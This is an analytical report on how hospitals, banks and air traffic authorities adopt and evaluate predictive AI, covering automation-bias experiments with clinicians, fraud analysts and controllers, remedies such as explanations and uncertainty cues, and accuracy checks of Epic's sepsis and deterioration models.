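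Yet buying from Epic, the dominant vendor, does not seem to discourage hospitals from checking their models. Epic's customers were more likely than other vendors' customers to have tested all or most of their models for accuracy (80% against 52%) and to have built models of their own (56% against 38%). More of them may also have the staff to run a test. An independent hospital with a small vendor and no data scientists looks more exposed than a large system that buys nearly everything from Epic.

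Some evidence suggests that hospitals that check their predictive models more thoroughly are slower to adopt generative AI. Among hospitals that were using generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year, those that carried out all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that carried out just one. This is what we would expect from Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition. But hospitals that did no checks were also less likely to be using it already than those that did one, so more checking does not always go with slower adoption.

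In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias, and 18% did not know whether it monitored them. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. Most hospitals (74%) named more than one body as accountable for evaluation, most often a special committee (66%) or the heads of departments (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where risk managers and auditors check models independently of the people who use them. Sharing accountability works if each body does its own check, but each can easily assume that another has done it.

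### Banks and air traffic authorities

For banks, FICO's *Fraud in the Age of AI* gives a lower figure for use than the hospital surveys do. Finextra Research surveyed 202 fraud professionals worldwide in association with FICO, which sells fraud detection software. Of their organisations, 28% had fully deployed machine-learning fraud detection at scale, and most of the others were at stages ranging from a pilot to limited use.

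This does not mean that hospitals are ahead of banks. A hospital counts as a user if it has one model, while a bank that scores all its card payments but not its transfers might not call its system fully deployed. A bank may also receive scores from a card network such as Visa without considering them its own AI. If FICO had asked whether any learned model influenced any decision to block a payment, the share would surely have been much higher.

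In the same survey, 99% of organisations said they planned to use agentic AI, which can take actions with some autonomy, in fraud prevention within two years. The planned uses ranged from helping staff to making core decisions. It is hard to believe that nearly every bank will make serious use of it so soon when 47% have difficulty fitting AI into their existing fraud controls. Both figures are useful to a software seller, because the 47% suggests that banks still have plenty to buy and the 99% suggests that their competitors are about to buy it.

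In FICO's survey, models from outside vendors had the greatest influence on fraud decisions at 41% of institutions, compared with 28% for models built in-house. A bank that relies mainly on a vendor's model may be unable to retrain it when fraudsters change their methods, even if the bank has skilled analysts. FICO presents reliance on vendors as an advantage because specialists can adjust models faster than most banks can, which may well be true for as long as the bank has a contract with the vendor.

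A third of respondents described their false positive rates as high or very high, as did half of those in Asia and the Pacific. These ratings are respondents' own judgements, so a rate of 93 false alerts in every 100 might seem normal to an analyst who is used to it and very high to one whose last system did better. FICO credits regulation and more mature systems for the better ratings in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but different expectations could also explain them.

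Commercial and official surveys of health care also disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a poll of 120 health systems by Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, which found that 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. The hospital association's survey found that 81% of hospitals were already using AI in 2025. Health systems would be expected to report more use than hospitals in general, because independent hospitals lag far behind. The association's broad definition of AI may explain some of the difference, because an executive asked about AI applications may not think of a regression model that has run in the intensive care unit for years.

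Adoption percentages are less useful for air traffic management, where a single authority often runs a whole country's en route control. When the FAA expanded SMART, for example, it took US adoption from partial to complete in one decision. A more useful survey would record which planning tasks each authority gives to a learned model, how often planners reject the model's advice, and whether the previous system still works.

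### What the questionnaires leave out

All these figures are self-reported by institutions. MedTech Dive notes that enthusiasm for AI and concern about bias may have led hospitals to overstate how much they use or evaluate models. The questions are also broad. A hospital that compared one month of scores with outcomes before launch can say it evaluated the model for accuracy, and it does not have to report what it found.

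Non-response adds to the uncertainty because about half of hospitals did not answer in 2024. The researchers weighted the replies to match the national mix of size, ownership, region and several other characteristics, but could not adjust for interest in AI. If 50% of the hospitals that did not answer used predictive AI, the national figure would be about 61% instead of 71%.

The survey measures use rather than dependence, and more responses would not change that. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of 9.4 uses out of 16, which shows how widely they used it but not whether they could manage without it. The American Hospital Association's 2026 form goes further than earlier ones, with questions about whether early-detection algorithms for sepsis are in routine use or still in pilots, and for what share of its tools a hospital has information on development and testing. But it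 has no question about what staff do when a model is unavailable, whether they have practised doing it, or whether the hospital has cut other checks since the model arrived. The answers therefore don't distinguish a ward where staff would hardly notice the loss of the sepsis score from one where they have stopped looking for sepsis without it.

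## Experiments on when people follow wrong advice

In the standard experiment on automation bias, professionals judge cases with and without a system's advice. The researchers deliberately make the advice wrong in some cases, and measure the bias by how much less accurate the professionals are on those cases when they see the advice.

The size of the drop in accuracy depends on what researchers compare it with. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses each participant's own unaided answer as the baseline. It counts a "negative consultation" when someone changes a correct judgement of a slide to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI prediction. Other studies compare cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice, which usually gives a bigger gap. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, 85% with good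 advice and 60% with bad advice, the gap between good and bad advice is 25 percentage points, but only 10 of those are harm from the bad advice. The other 15 are the improvement that good advice would have brought.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Most recent clinical experiments test errors of commission, because they give advice on every case. On a ward or at a fraud desk, errors of omission may well be the greater danger, because the system raises no alert in nearly all cases.

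### Physicians with flawed chatbot advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to critically evaluate the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

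Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received flawed advice. Scores averaged 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with clean advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

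These averages understate the effect because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those participants, their reasoning scores on the flawed cases fell by roughly 40 points.

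No group worked without advice, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping rather than bad advice harming. The trial is also small. Its results cover 44 participants, six fewer than the 50 listed in its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the chatbot's age matters less than it would if the chatbot had produced them. A better model would make fewer errors, but physicians could still believe the ones it made.

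Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record physicians' answers before showing them any advice. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer of CORA, a language model assistant that looks up and cites medical literature, and could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors, but by the paper's counts CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight.

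CORA's advice helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35% (22% to 49%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

That contrast rests on small numbers, and the physicians judged the citations themselves. A physician who has already begun to doubt her answer may be more likely to decide that a source supports the advice, so that judgment could be partly a result of being persuaded rather than the cause.

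In both experiments, people did better after right advice and worse after wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, reports that accuracy rose by 13.4 points after AI feedback if the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points if it was wrong. Among students, the loss was 9.6 points. At the whole group's rates, average accuracy would rise even if the AI were right on only slightly more than a quarter of the images. A rise in average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that people catch the system's mistakes.

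### What the newer trials changed

The best-known earlier result is much more dramatic. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

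| Readers | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers correctly read fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Like the trial in Pakistan, this study compared good advice with bad advice, so the harm relative to reading alone was probably smaller than these drops of 37 to 60 points.

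In a randomised study of clinicians judging written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the common hope that clinicians will notice when a model is wrong if they can see why it reached its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Later work confirms the basic finding against a stricter baseline, which is how accurate people are without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. The newer studies also support the idea that beginners are more vulnerable to wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* adds that beginners tend to gain the most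 when the advice is right. A hospital that kept AI away from its junior doctors would therefore protect them from its errors but also deny them most of its help.

The estimate of how often this happens has changed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found automation bias "in its purest form" about 7% of the time and concluded that it did not appear to be the main bias. Time pressure did not make it measurably more frequent, although the sample contained few cases. But people under time pressure did move closer to the AI's wrong estimates, which made their errors worse.

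The 7% is far below the mammography figures, but the denominators differ. If it follows the method of the 2024 pathology paper, it is a share of all assisted judgements, including those for which the AI was right. By that measure, Chanda and colleagues' 35% becomes 17 out of 736, or 2.3%. A hospital can use the smaller figure to estimate how many of its decisions the advice spoils overall, and the larger one to judge how far it can rely on its physicians to catch the AI's errors.

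People also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whatever the label. However, a colleague's mistake does not spread the way a shared model's does.

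### Missing what the system does not flag

Older software for reading mammograms marks suspicious areas, so an unmarked area can seem healthy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study in which incorrect prompts from such software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

The classic air traffic experiment, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), also compares performance with and without the system. Experienced controllers worked in a simulator with an aid that detected conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. They performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but with an imperfect aid they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than with no aid.

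The result fits the theory that busy people stop watching what a reliable system monitors for them. It does not depend on how the aid computed its warnings, so it should also apply to a learned model that misses a conflict. But Metzger and Parasuraman used a hypothetical scenario, in response to proposals that pilots should choose their own routes and take primary responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Those changes would leave controllers with less to do until something went wrong. The experiment is also only loosely relevant to SMART, which advises planners rather than the controllers who separate aircraft.

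### Scores and explanations at a fraud desk

In two experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The retailer used a machine-learning model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined), to decide the clear cases automatically and left the uncertain ones to people. The analysts worked first with the payment data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation listing the six facts that had affected it most.

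In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) selected payments so that half were fraudulent. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) kept the actual share of fraudulent payments, 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The ranges below cover three explanation methods.

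| Study and information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| With score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| With score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
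| With score and explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster, but they were no more accurate than chance. In the second, it made them both faster and more accurate. The second study is the better guide to real work, because half of the first study's sample was fraud, and analysts who expect few frauds will do badly on such a sample. Even so, accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. An analyst who approved every payment in the second study would have caught no fraud but been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table.

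Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, this comes to

loss = (0.8 × value of honest payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest payments).

The figure of 4 includes an honest customer's future purchases, and the figure of 3 includes penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract. If every payment were worth the same, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue. The analysts lost 9.5% with the data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could be due to chance. They were clearly faster with the score, though practice may explain some of the gain, since all three analysts saw the data-only payments first.

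Neither study planted false scores or counted how often analysts followed wrong ones, so there is no figure for automation bias among fraud analysts to compare with the clinical ones. Both studies also leave out errors of omission. The retailer's model approved 82% of payments automatically, and analysts could have caught a fraud among them only if one of the retailer's own rules flagged it.

### Rejecting good advice

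In the dermatology experiment, physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting CORA's right advice than by following its wrong advice. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of them. With CORA's help, the physicians were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone. Their accuracy would have been about 91% if they had accepted every right correction, or about 85% if they had instead resisted every wrong one.

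Trials on harder clinical reasoning show something similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Those with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. Distrust may not be the reason, since some physicians may not have known how to get useful answers from it. In a later trial by the same group on how to treat patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. *AI Consilium*, which summarises both trials, also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis, but physicians using AI again did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

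The experiments used written cases with the relevant facts already assembled, and assembling those facts is much of a doctor's work, so the results don't show that hospitals should remove the physician. But if a hospital trained its staff only to be suspicious of AI, the valid corrections they rejected could outnumber the extra AI errors they caught.

Air traffic controllers sometimes reject advice because it differs from how they would have solved the problem. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, argues that this mismatch partly explains why controllers have been slow to accept automated help. In an earlier project, MUFASA, 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own solutions to conflicts between aircraft. They accepted these replays more often, and responded to them faster, than advice that differed from their own approach.

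MAHALO, a successor project in the European Union's air traffic research programme, SESAR, tried this with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recorded how 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden solved conflicts between aircraft. A few weeks later, they showed the controllers advice that imitated the individual, advice that imitated the group, and advice from a learned model that optimised safe separation and short routes without regard to anyone's habits. The personal advice was partly a workaround, because there was too little data to train a reliable model for each controller.

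The results did not consistently favour personal advice. In one Italian scenario, controllers changed the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles after receiving the optimised advice and 1.62 after receiving the personal advice. In Sweden, controllers tended to prefer the personal advice, probably because the optimised model there kept aircraft about 10.5 miles apart, further than many of them thought necessary. The Italian version had a target of 6 to 8 miles. Controllers whose habits were closer to the optimised advice generally liked it better.

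None of the advice in MAHALO was deliberately wrong, so it cannot show how controllers would deal with a failing aid. Counting every rejection as under-trust would also overstate the problem, because a controller who replaces one safe solution with another may lose a little efficiency and some time, whereas a physician who rejects a correct diagnosis may harm the patient.

### Which remedies work

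Explanations did not remove the harm in Jabbour and colleagues' study, and at the fraud desk they slowed the analysts without improving their decisions. When Amarasinghe and colleagues showed the analysts explanations made of random or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp, the analysts did about as well as with real ones. Yet genuine explanations made them more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation.

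The explanations may have caused the analysts to miss more frauds. The analysts caught about 39% of frauds with explanations and 49% without them. This difference was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to rule out a real drop of that size.

CORA's citations are explanations that a physician can check. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters found a source supporting its answer, and 66% when they did not. But sometimes a source seemed to support a wrong answer, and these are the cases that matter for automation bias. In MAHALO, showing controllers more of the reasoning did not make them accept more advice overall, and those whose habits differed from the model's often liked it less. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, points out that a good explanation ought to lower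 acceptance of poor advice. An institution that judges explanations by how often staff accept the advice therefore rewards persuasive explanations even when the advice is wrong.

Showing uncertainty looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial much like the one in Pakistan, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and deliberate errors in three. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

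That is the clearest success of any remedy here, though the interval for its effect runs from almost nothing to nearly the whole loss in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The trial also tested the overall accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either might have produced the effect. Planted errors are a favourable test for the traffic light, because the other models had no part in making them. If language models from different companies make the same errors, the light may be green for those errors.

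Another option is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. The dermatology and radiography studies both did this, and participants still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources.

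Judging first takes longer: at the fraud desk, analysts took 28 seconds more per decision without the score than with it. For the bank that receives 10,790 alerts a day, that would add about 84 hours of work daily, or 12 more analysts working seven hours each.

The evidence on training is the weakest, because all the physicians in both chatbot trials had received it. Qazi and colleagues' result shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. Untrained physicians might have done worse, and a trial could test this by giving the course to only half of its participants.

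### Planted errors and rare ones

In the Pakistani trial, the group given bad advice received it in half of its cases, and no hospital would knowingly keep a system that was wrong so often. Researchers plant errors because real ones are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without a machine-learning model whose errors were not planted. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. At that rate, Qazi and colleagues' 264 case readings would have included about six pieces of wrong advice, too few to learn from.

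In the lung trial, only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, or one for every ten times the model was wrong. The rate for CORA was nearly one in five. If people grow complacent as errors become rarer, the lung trial would be expected to have the higher rate. But the tasks, readers and errors all differ, so the comparison does not refute the theory. To test it properly, researchers would have to give similar professionals the same errors at different frequencies, over weeks rather than an afternoon.

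A short simulation can still supply one part of a useful calculation. The share of decisions that wrong advice spoils is

harm = *e* × *r* × *a*,

where *e* is how often the system is wrong, *r* is how often the person would have been right alone in those cases, and *a* is how often he or she then gives up the right answer. For CORA this is 12.5% × 52% × 35%, or about 2.3%. Experiments estimate *a*, while *e* has to come from accuracy checks on the system in use. If CORA were wrong only 2% of the time and nothing else changed, the harm would fall to about 0.4%. Even if months of good advice had taught the physicians to give in every time, it would be only about 1%. Rarer errors can therefore do less damage in total even as people become worse at catching each one.

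Months of use could also change *r*, and an experiment with a single session cannot measure that change. If staff lose their unaided skill, as the colonoscopy study suggests they might, they will reach fewer right answers on their own and so have fewer to abandon when the advice is wrong. Measured automation bias would then fall while the institution became more dependent on the system.

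## Accuracy checks of hospital warning scores in use

The apparent accuracy of a hospital warning score depends heavily on how researchers check it. The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, and estimates of its AUROC at one hospital range from 0.47 to 0.87.

### Building and testing a sepsis score

Sepsis, in which the body's response to infection makes organs fail, has vague early symptoms, so the developer of a warning score first has to decide which recorded events will count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues applied the Sepsis-3 definition in their 2026 study of four health systems. They counted a case as sepsis if staff had taken a culture to look for infection and given at least two doses of antibiotics. The patient's score on a standard scale of organ function also had to worsen by two points or more at about the same time. The developer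 then fits a model to past hospital stays to find which measurements tend to precede these events.

Epic's current sepsis model has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and drugs given. The model adds up the results of many small decision trees, a method known as gradient boosting. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Epic suggested an alert threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, but each hospital sets its own.

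Anyone who tests the model also has to choose a prediction window, which is how soon after a score sepsis must develop for the score to count as correct. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. They would have needed to look at only four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

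The definition of sepsis matters just as much. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the current model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. The test compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis, using thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alerts.

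| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet it.

The Sepsis-3 definition requires cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated patients. It may also put the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. The model's median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before that point. Sepsis may be easier to spot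 in a written case than on a busy ward, but a warning that comes before a patient meets the definition can still come after a doctor would have started treatment.

### The first Epic model at Michigan

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, like the Epic Deterioration Index, and Epic had fitted it to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

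Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the paper's figures give these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
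| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Since sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays, a flagged patient was a little under twice as likely to have it as the average patient. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 463 cases.

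The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 660 received antibiotics in good time. It could have helped most with the other 183, whom clinicians had not treated in time. They accounted for 7% of all patients with sepsis and one in every 38 flagged stays.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

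A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67% it already did, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

Differing definitions of sepsis better explain the gap between Michigan's results and Epic's more favourable ones. A Michigan researcher said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Michigan used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. Another study of the first model, by Cull and colleagues and cited by Dutta and colleagues, used diagnostic codes and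 found an AUROC of 0.83. Its patients were different too, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Scores that follow the doctor

A warning adds little if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined what the first model had predicted before staff suspected sepsis. They used the same threshold of 6 and studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that staff suspected sepsis. Lactate can build up in the blood during sepsis.

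| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the last cut-off, the PPV was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert did not help staff predict who would develop it. With the scores cut off at the blood culture order alone, the AUROC was 0.53, the lowest figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, which compares the model's accuracy to a coin toss.

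The pattern arises because the first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. A test that counts the higher score as a prediction credits the model with what the doctor already suspected. This would have happened often, because in 85% of sepsis cases at Michigan, staff had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

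Sepsis is also harder to predict earlier because the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis definition to 0.51 for those made before staff showed suspicion of sepsis. The AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The difficulty of early prediction might therefore explain roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, and the model's reliance on what doctors had already done might explain the rest.

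Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and found that it improved patient outcomes. Showing that the model improves outcomes requires different evidence from showing that it predicts sepsis before doctors suspect it.

### What the revised model improved

Epic released the current version of its sepsis model in 2022. It trained this version on the Sepsis-3 definition and allowed hospitals to retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study compared the old and new models on the same patients, after the new one had been retrained locally. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the old model's PPV ranged from 7% to 14%, and the new one's from 13% to 26%. The new model performed better at every site and every threshold.

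The model also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

Staff could see the alerts, which weakens this test. An alert might lead a doctor to take cultures and give antibiotics, and because these are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, doing so could make the alert look correct. The health systems' sepsis rates did not change when they switched models, which suggests that the bias was small.

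Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently. They too found no loss of accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition when they counted only scores from before any order for cultures or antibiotics. But when they used the first lactate order as the cut-off, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their conclusion that accuracy did not decline significantly before doctors recognised sepsis seems too generous, because at Michigan a lactate test was the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis in 47% of cases.

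The published figures also leave out some of the earliest cases. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had not had a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

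Most studies judge the model by each patient's highest score, but staff receive alerts one at a time. In a preprint covering 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the model both by highest score and hour by hour. They used Epic's general version without local retraining. By highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

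Other studies found a smaller drop. When each score was judged separately, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, with a 12-hour window, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, with an eight-hour window. Both studies used locally trained models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, so the early onset of most sepsis probably did little to raise the measured accuracy.

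The Tufts study also tested temporarily muting further alerts about a patient, as Duke's hospitals do to limit alert fatigue. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and the mute can then suppress a later, correct one.

### Simple scores against proprietary ones

Hospitals can also use a score that needs no learned model, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in which staff add up points for abnormal vital signs and can do so on paper. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS, its revision NEWS2 and an older public score, MEWS, with three proprietary scores that use AI, across 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The outcome was deterioration, meaning death on the ward or transfer from it to intensive care, and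 it occurred in 4.6% of stays. The last two columns show results at a moderate-risk threshold, set to give each score roughly the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | Public | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | Public | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% |
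| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| MEWS | Public | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% |

eCART, which uses gradient boosting, caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while flagging 41,540 fewer stays. A learned model can therefore do much better than a simple score. But NEWS did better than the Epic Deterioration Index, catching more deteriorations with fewer alerts.

At a higher threshold, the comparison between Epic's index and NEWS is less clear. Epic's index caught 2,271 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but flagged 13,495 fewer stays. Its median warning time was one hour, against eight for NEWS. Edelson and colleagues counted every missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, so the medians partly reflect how many deteriorations each score missed. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations at this threshold, so its median was zero however early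 its other warnings came.

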